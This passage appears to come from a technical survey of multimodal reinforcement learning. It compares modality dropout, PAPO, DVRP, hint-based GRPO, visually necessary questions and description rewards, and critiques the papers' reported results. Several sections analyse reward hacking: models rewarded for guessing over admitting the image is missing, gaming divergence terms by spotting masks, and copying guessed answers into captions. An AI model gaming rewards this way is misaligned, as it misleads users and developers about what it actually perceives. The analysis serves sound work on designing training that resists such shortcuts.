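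Recent papers report that modality dropout makes models much more robust to a missing channel but slightly less accurate when all channels are present. *ECG-R1* (2026) describes a model that interprets heart recordings from both the raw signal and an image. Without the image, its diagnostic accuracy was 36.8 per cent after ordinary training and 77.9 per cent after training with modality dropout. Dropout lowered its accuracy with both channels by about 1.7 points. *AffectVerse* (2026) describes a model that recognises emotions. A missing channel lowered its score by 5.1 per cent without dropout, about 1.9 per cent at a dropout rate of 0.15, and 0.7 per cent at a rate of 0.30. On complete inputs, dropout lowered the score by 0.57 per cent at the lower rate and 1.95 per cent at the higher rate. *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout for Disease Detection* (2025)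 uses learned placeholders instead of zeros for dropped channels, and trains on single and combined channels in the same step.

These scores measure how well a model performs when a channel is missing. A model could do well on all of them and still follow the caption whenever one is present.

### Which channel to hide

The table compares four policies on the earlier example of the red bus photo and its caption. Assuming four colours are equally common, a guess is right 25 per cent of the time. "Caption first" uses the photo only if the caption is missing, and "photo first" does the reverse.

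| Training data | Caption only | Photo only | Caption first | Photo first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each channel hidden in 10% of examples, never both | 0.925 | 0.925 | 1 | 1 |
| Caption hidden in 20% | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Photo hidden in 20% | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Caption replaced by a wrong one in 20% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

Random dropout penalises a policy that uses only the caption and one that uses only the photo equally, so it trains the model to work with either channel but not to favour the photo. Hiding only the caption favours the photo, because the model then has to read photos to get the full reward. The answer must still be recoverable from the photo, or the model will only learn to guess.

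Hiding the caption in some training examples forces the model to rely on the photo in those examples. Whether it also learns to rely on the photo when a caption is present depends on the model. Since a missing caption is easy to notice, a model can still earn full reward by using the photo only when there is no caption. Removing captions from all the training data avoids this problem during training. So does replacing some captions with plausible wrong ones, which the model can't detect without looking at the photo.

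A simple linear model shows how the habit could carry over. Let the caption and photo contribute $c_C$ and $c_P$ to an output that should equal 1. If training hides the caption with probability $q$, the average squared error is

$$(1-q)(1-c_C-c_P)^2 + q(1-c_P)^2,$$

which is zero only when $c_P = 1$ and $c_C = 0$. The model then ignores the caption even when it is present. If training instead hides each channel with probability $q$, the minimum is at $c_C = c_P = (1-q)/(2-3q)$, or 0.53 when $q$ is 0.1. When caption and photo disagree, the two contributions cancel and the model has no preference. A linear model can't switch strategies when it notices a blank, whereas a large network can, so its behaviour may fall anywhere between these results and the table.

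#### Hiding the evidence and keeping the reward

Hiding the intended channel can teach a model to guess if the reward stays the same. Suppose training blanks a photo of a bus, provides no caption, and asks for the bus's color, and most buses in the data are red. GRPO samples five answers, of which four say "red" and one says that it can't see a photo. If the hidden bus is red, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each guess gets an advantage of 0.5 and the honest answer gets −2. If the bus is blue, all five rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero. Any update from these rewards therefore makes the model more likely to guess and less likely to say that it can't see the photo.

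Blind training can improve a model's reasoning, as in the geometry experiments, but it also rewards guessing. To avoid this, a designer can reward the model for reporting that the image is missing, or use the damaged image only for comparison and give no reward for answering from it.

### Comparing responses with and without the image

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, made such a comparison part of reinforcement learning. They had examined 200 mistakes by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model trained with GRPO, and blamed 67 per cent of them on misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, samples responses $o$ to a question $q$ with the true image $I$ and rewards correct answers as usual. It then blacks out 60 per cent of the image's patches, chosen at random, and calculates how probable the same responses would have been with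 the masked image:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)}{\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I_{\text{mask}})}$$

A ratio near 1 suggests that the hidden patches made no difference. The full objective, which training makes as large as possible, is

$$\mathcal J_{\text{PAPO}} = \mathcal J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}] - \eta_1 H[\pi_\theta] - \eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}].$$

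The KL term is the average of $\log r$ over the model's own responses. The penalty for moving away from the reference model uses the same measure, but training increases the KL term here. The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and $\gamma$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are weights. mDPO's image preference makes a similar comparison for preference data.

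Wang and colleagues trained on 38,800 visual questions from the ViRL39K dataset. The table shows average percent accuracy across nine test sets.

| Model | Base algorithm | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 |

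The largest improvement the paper reports, a relative gain of 17.5 per cent, is misleading because the baseline DAPO run had collapsed. When Wang and colleagues added an entropy penalty to that run, its average rose to 62.3, less than one point below PAPO's.

PAPO's gain over GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model also depends on the baseline. When both were trained without the penalty for diverging from the reference model, GRPO scored 61.3 and PAPO scored 61.5. More of the gain remained on the smaller model, which scored 50.2 with GRPO and 53.2 with PAPO.

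In the main comparison, about three fifths of the larger model's total gain came from one test, counting objects in artificial scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9 to 89.8 per cent. The text of a counting question contains few clues to the answer, so this is good evidence that the model got better at using images for that task. The evidence from the model's mistakes is more mixed. Of 60 questions that the GRPO model had failed by misreading the image, PAPO's model answered 41 per cent correctly, misread the image again on 24 per cent, and made some other kind of mistake on 25 per cent.

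Training on distorted images can also help without any divergence term. NoisyRollout, an earlier method, has the model respond to distorted images and adds those responses to the training groups. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it averaged 50.6, slightly above PAPO, and the two methods together reached 51.9. However, NoisyRollout scored lower than GRPO on four of the nine sets.

The choice of mask mattered too. Wang and colleagues tried using another network to find the most prominent parts of each image and hiding those first, but hiding random patches worked better. Blacking out the whole image gave the 3-billion-parameter model an average of 48.5, compared with 49.3 for the 60 per cent mask at the same $\gamma$. They suggest that a completely black image teaches the model to respond to whether an image is present, regardless of its content.

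#### Why training collapsed

Raising $\gamma$ from 0.005 to 0.02 improved the smaller model's average from 48.6 to 49.9, but at 0.04 it collapsed and scored 34.4. The larger model collapsed at 0.02 without the entropy terms. Its responses began sensibly and then drifted into unrelated words and numbers, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token as in an ordinary GRPO model.

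The reward for a correct answer can't exceed 1, but the divergence has no upper limit, so the model can keep increasing it. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 with the true image and 0.1 with the masked image. Then $\log r$ is 1.6. If training pushes the masked probability down to 0.001, $\log r$ rises to 6.2, although the model's response to the true image hasn't changed.

*To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) raises this objection about a related problem in text reasoning, where the aim is to keep a model's reasoning different from that of a model that has memorised the answers. It adds that the divergence is summed over tokens, so its random variation grows with response length and can outweigh the rest of the training signal. The paper replaces the divergence with a bounded measure.

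PAPO's method of estimating the divergence may make matters worse. The paper gives the estimate as $r - \log r - 1$, which is 6.7 for a token that is ten times as likely with the true image and 94.4 for one that is a hundred times as likely. GRPO's usual penalty uses the inverse ratio, which would give 1.4 and 3.6 for the same tokens. If the code follows the printed formula, a few extreme tokens could dominate the term.

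Wang and colleagues noticed that a collapsing model's entropy rose on both the true and the masked image, so they added the two entropy penalties to prevent this. The next table compares remedies for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.8 |
| PAPO, stronger penalty for leaving the reference model | 60.4 |
| PAPO, entropy penalty with the true image | 61.1 |
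| PAPO, both entropy penalties | 61.7 |

Penalizing only the entropy with the masked image delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The penalties also had to be large enough, since weights of 0.03 and 0.05 prevented the collapse and 0.01 did not. The model that collapsed at 0.01 still averaged 59.4, above GRPO, because it scored 92.5 per cent on counting. A reader could have missed the collapse by looking only at the average.

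### A large divergence without reading the image

Like mDPO's image loss, PAPO's divergence term can reward a model for merely detecting that the photo is damaged. A model could copy the caption when the photo looks intact and produce an unrelated sentence when it sees black squares. The divergence would then be large even though the model never used what the photo shows.

The term also doesn't depend on whether a response is correct. PAPO adds it to the objective without multiplying it by the advantage, so a false description that becomes less likely when patches are missing can increase the objective as much as a true one. Similarly, in Xu's video experiment, penalizing answers that stayed the same after scrambling led to many more wrong answers that changed after scrambling.

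PAPO encourages a model to make its response less likely when the image is masked. Even for a model that reads images well, this is undesirable when the right answer is the same for the masked and original images. For example, if the answer depends on a label that fits in one patch, a 60 per cent mask leaves the label visible 40 per cent of the time. The same problem occurs when the question already contains the answer.

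PAPO's main protection is keeping the reward for correct answers and giving the divergence a small weight. A partial mask also leaves some real content visible, so the model has to do more than tell an image from a black rectangle. The entropy penalty discourages gibberish, but it partly works against the divergence term because the paper estimates entropy from the response sampled with the true image. Keeping that estimate low for the masked image keeps the same response likely when the image is masked.

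One test suggests that PAPO doesn't make models react to every image. When Wang and colleagues attached pictures of random noise to text-only questions from MMLU-Pro, the larger model scored 50.6 per cent when trained with PAPO and 50.8 per cent with GRPO. The paper's other evidence is mainly accuracy, error counts and maps of the model's attention. A test with other real images would show more directly whether the answers depend on what is in the picture.

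The comparison requires one more pass through the model for each response, but no extra sampling. It lengthened a training step from 361 to 428 seconds (19 per cent) for the smaller model and from 259 to 367 seconds (42 per cent) for the larger one.

### Adding an image that should make no difference

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, try to distinguish useful reactions to an image from useless ones. Their differential visual reasoning policy (DVRP) compares the true image with a masked copy and a noisy copy. The model's response should change when patches are missing and stay the same when the image is merely noisy:

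$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal J_{\text{DVRP}} = \mathcal J_{\text{GRPO}} &+ \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}] - \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{\text{noise}}]\\ &- \lambda_3\big(H[\pi_\theta^{\text{noise}}]+H[\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}]\big)\end{aligned}$$

They set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.01 and $\lambda_3$ to 0.05. The noisy image is $\sqrt{1-b}\,I + \sqrt{b}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $b$ is its share. This share starts high and falls almost to zero by the end of training.

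Before any of this training, adding noise to the images barely lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, while masking them lowered it much more. Its average accuracy on six sets of mathematical questions was 42.9 per cent with the original images, 42.7 with noisy images and 27.5 with masked images. On four medical benchmarks, the figures were 59.5, 59.2 and 38.6.

The next table shows the same model's average accuracy, in per cent, after training, over all ten sets.

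| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.4 |
| PAPO | 67.2 |
| GRPO with the mask term | 68.1 |
| GRPO with the noise term | 67.0 |
| Full DVRP | 69.7 |

The best proportion of patches to hide depended on the subject. GRPO alone averaged 70.4 per cent on the medical benchmarks. Adding the mask term raised this to 74.3 with 20 per cent of patches hidden, but only to 71.4 with 60 per cent hidden. Gao and colleagues suggest that heavy masking destroys small but important details such as lesions. For mathematics, they report the best results with 60 per cent hidden. But the paper's detailed comparison gives identical scores on all six mathematical sets for the mask term, the noise term and the full method, and these scores differ from those given for the separate terms elsewhere in the paper, so it is hard to tell how much each term contributed to the mathematics results.

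#### The evidence from missing images

Gao and colleagues motivate DVRP with tests of models trained with GRPO and DAPO. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on the six mathematical sets. The untrained model scored 43.0 with images.

| Algorithm | True images | Black or white images | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| DAPO | 55.8 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

They conclude that the trained models mostly ignore images. Their figures are surprising, though, because the GRPO model reportedly solved 34.1 per cent of Geometry3K problems without images, while masking the images cut the untrained model's accuracy on the same problems from 33.8 to 8.0 per cent. In Ye and colleagues' geometry experiments, models trained with diagrams lost nearly all their gains when tested without diagrams.

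The paper reports removing the images at evaluation. If so, the rise in DAPO's MathVista score with blank images results from testing without images and is not evidence about blind training. Scores like these would be easier to explain if the models had instead trained without images and then received them at test.

Five of the six DAPO scores with true images match, to within rounding, those of the run that collapsed in Wang and colleagues' experiments, although Gao and colleagues say they retrained the baselines. DAPO's apparent improvement without images may therefore reflect a failed run. The paper doesn't report the same test for DVRP, so it doesn't show whether DVRP made models depend more on images.

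The noise term rules out gaming the objective by changing the response after any visible damage. But black squares look different from noise, so a model could still copy the caption for both the clean and the noisy image and confidently give another answer whenever the image has black squares. The mask term would then be large, the noise term zero and both entropies low, so the model would satisfy every added term without using what the picture shows.

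DVRP needs two extra passes for each response, one with the masked image and one with the noisy image. Gao and colleagues report 1,000 to 2,000 seconds per training step on four A800 processors but give no comparable time for GRPO, so the added training time is unclear.

### Correcting for text at test time

Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025, *Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text-Debiased Hint-GRPO*) make the comparison with a missing image only after training. They found that Qwen2-VL-7B became more accurate on test questions without their images as GRPO training went on, and suspected this was because many training questions described the problem fully in words.

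Their correction runs the trained model twice for each token, once with the image and once without it. If $z_{\text{img}}$ and $z_{\text{text}}$ are the model's scores for a possible next token, the corrected score is

$$z = z_{\text{img}} + \gamma\,(z_{\text{img}} - z_{\text{text}}).$$

In one of their examples, points A, B and C lie on a circle with centre O, angle AOB is 110 degrees, and the task is to find angle ACB. In the diagram, C lies on the shorter arc, so the answer is 125 degrees. It would be 55 degrees if C were on the longer arc, as in the usual textbook picture. Suppose the scores for 55 and 125 are 2.0 and 1.8 with the diagram, and 2.0 and 1.0 without it. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the score for 55 stays at 2.0 and the score for 125 rises to 2.44, so the model switches to the right answer.

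The other part of the method, Hint-GRPO, deals with problems so hard that every sampled answer is wrong. It starts some of the model's responses with the first steps of a correct solution and lets the model finish them. For each problem, it samples three groups of responses, with none, a third and two thirds of the solution supplied, and trains on the first group that contains a right answer. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of geometry questions, calculated from the paper's separate results for each set.

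| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| GRPO | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| Hint-GRPO | 35.4 | 38.9 |
| Hint-GRPO with the correction | 36.3 | 40.0 |

Most of the improvement over GRPO came from the hints, which don't address which channel the model relies on. They may make the model rely less on the diagram, because a correct first step can state a length or angle that it should have read there, as a caption would.

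Removing the answer options from multiple-choice training questions is closer to hiding the unintended channel. Huang and colleagues did this so that the model had to work out each answer from the problem itself. With ordinary GRPO, the change raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on MathVista's geometry questions from 43.9 to 48.8 per cent.

Too strong a correction can lower the score. On Geo170K, another geometry set, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.6 per cent without the correction, 46.7 with $\gamma = 0.8$ and 44.7 with $\gamma = 1.6$. Subtracting the text-only scores penalises answers that the text rightly supports, and it amplifies any effect of the image, including a misreading. The correction can't create a false divergence during training, because it isn't part of the training objective, but it requires a second prediction for every token the model writes at inference. Separately,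 Hint-GRPO samples two groups instead of one during training, which took 20.5 per cent longer.

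## Tasks and rewards that only the intended channel can satisfy

Masking images during training changes the objective but not the questions, so a model can still earn reward from the text when the text contains the answer. Developers can instead write questions that nobody can answer without the image. Or they can keep the existing questions and reward the model for a good written description of the image as well as for the right answer.

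### Questions that need the image

Ye and colleagues set two conditions for a training task. The first is visual necessity, which means a model should rarely earn the reward without the image. The second is learnability, which means the model should sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so GRPO has both right and wrong answers to compare.

They tried to meet both conditions with pairs of computer-drawn coordinate plots. In the two K8 drawings, for example, the question about the lowest point's x-coordinate stays the same, but K8 moves, so the right answer changes from −1 to 6.

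The same two drawings also allow easier questions, which tell the model more about the target.

| Task | What the model is told | Answer for drawing 1 | Answer for drawing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a marked point | The name K8, and an arrow pointing to it | −1 | 6 |
| Finding a named point | The name K8 | −1 | 6 |
| Discovery | Only that the target is the lowest point | −1 | 6 |
| Identification | The same, but the model must name the point | K8 | K8 |

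The training set contained 2,880 questions, all discovery or identification, about drawings with 8 or 12 points. In a third of the pairs, the target moves, as K8 does. In another third, a different point becomes the target. In the rest, the drawing changes but the answer stays the same. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the right format. The reward did not refer to the image or compare the two drawings.

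#### Checking the questions before training

Before training, Ye and colleagues measured each question's visual necessity, the success rate with the image minus the rate without it. Without images, the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in 133 of 46,080 attempts, or 0.3 per cent. On about 93 per cent of the questions, it did better with the image and gave both right and wrong answers over repeated attempts.

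Visual necessity alone is not enough, because a model that always succeeds with the image and never without it has nothing left to learn from the question. By the earlier formula for mixed groups, at a success rate of 0.2, a group of five has a $1-0.2^5-0.8^5$, or about 67 per cent, chance of containing both right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 0.003, the chance is 1.5 per cent. In three runs with real images, 58 to 67 per cent of the groups for discovery questions were mixed at the first step. With grey canvases, the figure was 2 to 5 per cent.

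#### What the models learned

Ye and colleagues tested the models on new drawings with 20 points each, more than any drawing in training had. The table shows accuracy with real images during testing.

| Task | Before training | Real images, step 30 | Real images, step 100 | Grey canvases, step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a marked point | 0.610 | 0.820 | 0.890 | 0.640 |
| Finding a named point | 0.620 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.680 |
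| Discovery | 0.425 | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.385 |
| Identification | 0.825 | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.850 |

Accuracy at discovery roughly doubled, and the model also improved on the first two tasks, which it had never practised. Its discovery score fell to zero when grey canvases replaced the test images, so the trained model depended completely on the image. The training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on held-out drawings with 12 and 20 points kept rising until step 75, so the reward would have been a poor guide to when to stop training.

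The model improved partly because it got better at working out which point the question meant. On 35 of the 200 discovery questions, the untrained model could not name the target. It answered 5 of these correctly before training, 22 after 30 steps with real images, and 5 after training with grey canvases. The exact form of the question mattered less. When Ye and colleagues trained models to find named points and to identify targets, but never to do both at once, accuracy at discovery was only 0.042 lower, which could be chance.

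Blind training produced essentially none of the gain, whereas on Geometry3K it had produced much of it. Across four random seeds, models trained with real images scored 0.354 higher at discovery than those trained with grey canvases. But the blind models had almost no reward to learn from.

The caption runs described at the start are a better control, because they earned almost the same reward as the runs without captions. Their gain at discovery was only 0.120, compared with 0.323 for the runs without captions. A larger model had written the captions without seeing the questions, and they often left out the answer. On similar drawings, the untrained model could use the caption alone to answer 58 per cent of discovery questions about 8 points and 44.5 per cent of those about 12 points. Using the image could therefore still earn the models more reward, which probably explains part of their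 gain. Captions that always gave the answer might have reduced it further.

The caption-trained models still did worse when Ye and colleagues gave them captions at test as well, so an unfamiliar prompt doesn't explain the gap. Their accuracy was 0.610 to 0.655, compared with 0.730 to 0.760 for models trained and tested with images alone. Captions of 20-point drawings rarely contained the answer, so relying on them helped little.

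#### Mixing constructed and ordinary questions

Training only on coordinate plots made the model worse at other tasks. Ye and colleagues mixed the plots with ordinary visual questions from ViRL39K and kept training the same length. The table shows how much the model improved at discovery on 20-point drawings and how accurately it answered held-out ordinary questions.

| Constructed share of training | Gain at discovery | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
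|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.509 |
| None | −0.010 | 0.548 |
| One third | +0.275 | 0.519 |
| Two thirds | +0.270 | 0.522 |
| All | +0.330 | 0.419 |

The one-third mixture kept 83 per cent of the full gain at discovery. It matched the untrained model on ordinary questions but missed most of the improvement that ordinary training would have brought. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences between the mixtures mean little.

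Most of the loss in the last row came from multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 0.640 to 0.325. On numerical and free-text questions, the model stayed within 0.05 of the others. The coordinate questions have no answer options, so the model may have become worse at handling multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on MathVista without images also fell, from 0.366 to 0.258, which suggests that the damage was not mainly to its vision.

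At equal exposure to constructed questions, the one-third mixture did better at discovery than constructed questions alone (0.745 against 0.675). But the mixture had also trained for three times as many steps by then, so the ordinary questions may not be the reason for the difference.

#### Beyond coordinate plots

The new skill carried over to an older set of coordinate plots, where the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 0.768 to 0.948. It carried over much less to other kinds of images. Accuracy at reading marked points in plots of a different style rose by only 0.033 and 0.053 in two runs. With the one-third mixture, the score on BLINK, a broad test of visual perception, was 0.547, compared with 0.536 before training.

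Making questions require the image is also not enough to teach every visual skill. Ye and colleagues trained models on another constructed set with three question templates. Four versions of this training raised accuracy at reading marked values by 0.15 to 0.23, but none made the models better at finding named points. A designer therefore has to make sure that the questions require the image and also decide which visual operation they should require.

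Photographs are harder to use in this way because no program has a complete record of what they show. Ye and colleagues point to two earlier methods that avoid the problem by altering real material. ViCrit inserts a small error into a human-written caption and rewards the model for finding it. Visual Jigsaw shuffles the pieces of an image, or clips of a video, and rewards the model for restoring the order. Both tasks require visual evidence, and both reportedly raise benchmark scores, but neither paper tests whether blind training would have produced the same gains.

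The design also suits other channels. Documents with altered facts already prevent a model from earning the reward by answering from memory. Ye and colleagues suggest audio questions about sounds that a transcript leaves out, and tool tasks whose answer depends only on the returned result.

### When a caption helps

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *Gym-V*, a collection of 179 visual puzzles and games for training agents. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four of these, with images alone or with images and captions, and captions improved learning on all four. The difference was largest on a puzzle where the model must find the heaviest path through a drawn network. The model made little progress with images alone but quickly came close to the maximum reward with captions added.

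The two studies measured different things. Meng and colleagues report the reward during training, while the captions were still in the prompt. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the harm appeared only after the captions were removed. Captions would have looked helpful there too if judged by reward during training, since models with captions began by answering 52 to 57 per cent of the training questions correctly, compared with 29 to 34 per cent without.

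Still, the path puzzle shows why a designer might want captions. The puzzle appears to satisfy visual necessity but not learnability, because a model that almost never solves it has too few successes to learn from. A caption can help the model succeed more often, but what the model learns then depends on how much of the task remains after the caption has described the picture.

As in the geometry experiments, accuracy is roughly $rs$, where $r$ is the chance of reading the picture correctly and $s$ is the chance of then solving the problem. A perfect caption raises $r$ to 1. The numbers below are invented.

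| Stage | $r$ | $s$ | Accuracy | Mixed groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only, before training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Caption added | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 41% |
| After training with captions | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Caption removed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 34% |

In this case, the caption lets the model first learn to solve the problem. When the caption is later removed, the model succeeds often enough to start learning to read the picture. If training stops before the caption is removed, the model never practices reading the picture.

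Ye and colleagues' coordinate questions are different because they involve almost no problem-solving. Given the lowest point's location, a model only has to copy one of its coordinates, so $s$ is close to 1 from the start. The questions are meant to teach the model to find the point, and a caption that gives the coordinates removes the need to find it.

In Yao, Wu and colleagues' geometry results, adding full-text problems to partial-text ones made models better at problems that required the figure, which fits this account. Mixing the two kinds worked about as well as using them in turn, so a designer doesn't need a separate stage to remove the second channel, as long as many examples lack it.

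Some added text complements the image instead of competing with it. Meng and colleagues also tested prompts with and without the game's rules, which the image usually can't show. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, training made steady progress with the rules but largely failed without them. In Minesweeper, however, the model got more reward without the rules, perhaps because the numbers on the board already gave enough feedback.

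An agent can reasonably rely on a caption instead of a visual skill if, in its intended use, it will always receive an accurate caption of the game. If the caption may be missing or wrong, the designer needs to test the agent with the image alone before counting a rise in reward as progress.

### Rewarding a description that is enough to answer

For charts, scans and photographs, developers often have questions and answers but no program that can generate matching pairs. One alternative is to make the model describe the image and then check whether the description is enough to answer the question. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, do this as follows:

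1. The model receives the image and question and writes a description, then its reasoning, then an answer.
2. It earns a reward if the answer is correct.
3. The same model receives the question and the description, without the image, and answers again.
4. It earns a second reward if the new answer is correct.

If $c$ is the description, $q$ the question and $a^*$ the correct answer, the second reward is

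$$r_{\text{visual}} = \mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(c,q)=a^*\big],$$

where $f_\theta(c,q)$ is the model's answer without the image. A description such as "a vehicle outside a station" earns nothing here if the question is about the vehicle's colour, even if the first answer was right. Both rewards also include a term for format. The method calculates a separate advantage for each reward and gives them equal weight.

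Li, Yu and colleagues trained three models on about 47,000 questions and compared the method with training on the answer reward alone. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The second reward added 1.5 to 3.5 points. The larger lead that the paper emphasizes for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 52.2 against 44.5, is over a model trained only on mathematics. Nearly half of MiMo's improvement over answer-only training came from one benchmark, VisNumBench, which tests a sense of number and quantity.

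The gains over the untrained models are also hard to attribute to better vision. Half of the smaller Qwen model's improvement from the answer reward came from HallusionBench, where its score rose from 27.1 to 67.4. That benchmark has yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score far above 27.1, and the untrained model was probably failing to give usable answers.

#### Did it reduce shortcuts?

To measure shortcuts directly, Li, Yu and colleagues gave each description and question to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the image. Their language shortcut rate is the share of all questions that the trained model answered correctly but Gemini could not answer from the description. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the rate for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was 8.4 per cent with the second reward and 9.1 per cent without it. The larger model's rate was 8.7 per cent with or without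 the reward. These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark results and differ slightly from those printed in the paper.

The second reward therefore had little effect on this measure. But the measure is imperfect, because it would count a language shortcut even when a model left a detail out of its description but still used the image to answer. On ViLP, a benchmark built to expose reliance on prior knowledge, the second reward added 1.3 points for the larger Qwen model and 1.1 for MiMo.

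One possible reason is that the printed formulas apply the advantage from the second reward to the text the model writes in the second pass, when it has no image. If the training followed them, it would teach the model to reason from descriptions more than to write better ones. That would also fit the results on text-only tests, where the larger Qwen model scored 56.1 on MMLU-Pro with both rewards and 53.4 with the answer reward alone. But the code may differ from the formulas, since the paper presents the second reward as a reward for the description.

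#### A smaller reward for the caption

Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, use a similar check for a different reason. They noticed that ordinary GRPO led models to write short, uninformative reasoning that was good enough for easy training questions but failed on harder ones. Their model must write a caption, then reasoning, then an answer. The language part of the same model tries to answer from the caption, and the total reward is

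$$R = r_a + r_f + 0.1\,r_c,$$

where $r_a$ is for a correct answer, $r_f$ for the format and $r_c$ for a caption that leads to the right answer.

The caption reward is small, but GRPO's normalisation can magnify it, just as it can magnify the small bonus for using a zoom tool. The model can therefore keep learning to write captions after it has learned to answer the question, when the answer reward alone would give every response the same score.

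Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 272,600 questions, which took about 1,500 GPU hours. They report that the trained model, Visionary-R1, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models when that work began, on several visual reasoning benchmarks. However, in tests by Li, Yu and colleagues, who developed a competing method, Visionary-R1 averaged 33.9, slightly below the untrained model's 35.5. Both models had the same implausibly low scores on HallusionBench, so part of this result may again be due to the form of the answers.

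#### Putting the answer in the description

In both methods, the model receives the question before it describes the image, so it can guess the answer from the text and write the guess into the description. It might write "a red bus" when asked about the colour of a bus, because most buses in the training data are red. If the guess is right, the second pass copies it and the description earns its reward.

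Let $g$ be the chance that a guess from the text is right, and $v$ the chance that an answer from the image is right. With the answer reward alone, the two strategies earn $g$ and $v$ on average. If the guessing model always includes its guess in the description, and the other model's descriptions always preserve its answer, the strategies earn $2g$ and $2v$ with both rewards, so the better strategy stays the same. If the text always gives the answer, guessing earns the maximum of 2, and the reward still doesn't favour the image. The check ensures that the description contains enough information, but not that the information came from the image.

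A model that knows the question while it writes the description may answer it directly and so exploit the caption score. For this reason, *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) hides the question during that step, which makes the score harder to exploit. The drawback is that the description then has to cover anything a question might ask about.

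*CapRL* (2025) applies the idea to captioning. A separate language model, which can't see the image, answers multiple-choice questions from the caption, and its accuracy is the caption's reward. *CapRL++* (2026) extends this to video. A caption written for general use can't be built around one guessed answer, and a separate model is less likely to share habits with the captioning model that let it answer correctly from a vague caption. Both papers present this reward as an improvement on asking a judge to rate captions, because such judges can favour long or short captions regardless of content.

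A caption can still contain false details that don't affect any of the questions. *CCCaption* (2026) lists overlong descriptions and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has brought to captioning, and rewards correctness as well as completeness.

### Rewarding checked visual facts

Another approach compares the model's description of the image with known facts. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, start from a geometry problem that a model solved correctly while describing a triangle that wasn't in the diagram. A reward for correct answers reinforces such responses along with those that describe the diagram accurately. Yao, Wang and colleagues give a similar example in which a trained model earned a high reward for answering a question about a chart correctly but had invented the visual evidence.

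Xiao and colleagues examined how common the problem was by training two Qwen models on Geometry3K with ordinary rewards and analysing their mistakes on two mathematics benchmarks. They attributed 68 to 78 per cent of the mistakes to misreading the image. They also compared each model's perception before and after training on 50 problems and found no significant difference. This comparison was too small to show much, because each model's perception changed on only six problems, and the result would have been significant only if all six changes had gone the same way.

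Their method adds a reward for perception:

1. A strong proprietary model solves each training problem in writing, and the researchers keep the solutions with correct answers.
2. A language model extracts the visual facts from each solution, such as "GE = 10" or that two lines are perpendicular.
3. During training, another language model judges whether each fact appears in the response.
4. The response earns a reward equal to the share of facts it contains.

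A response that states three of four facts gets a visual reward of 0.75. With $m$ facts, and $o_j$ equal to 1 if the judge finds fact $j$ in the response, the full reward is

$$r = \alpha r_f + \beta r_a + \gamma\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} o_j + r_p,$$

where $r_f$ is again for format, $r_a$ is for the answer, $r_p$ discourages repetition, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

This gives the model something to learn from even when every answer in a group is wrong and the answer reward is zero for all of them, because some responses will have read the diagram better than others. It also credits the facts that matter to the solution and ignores details such as the colour of a line.

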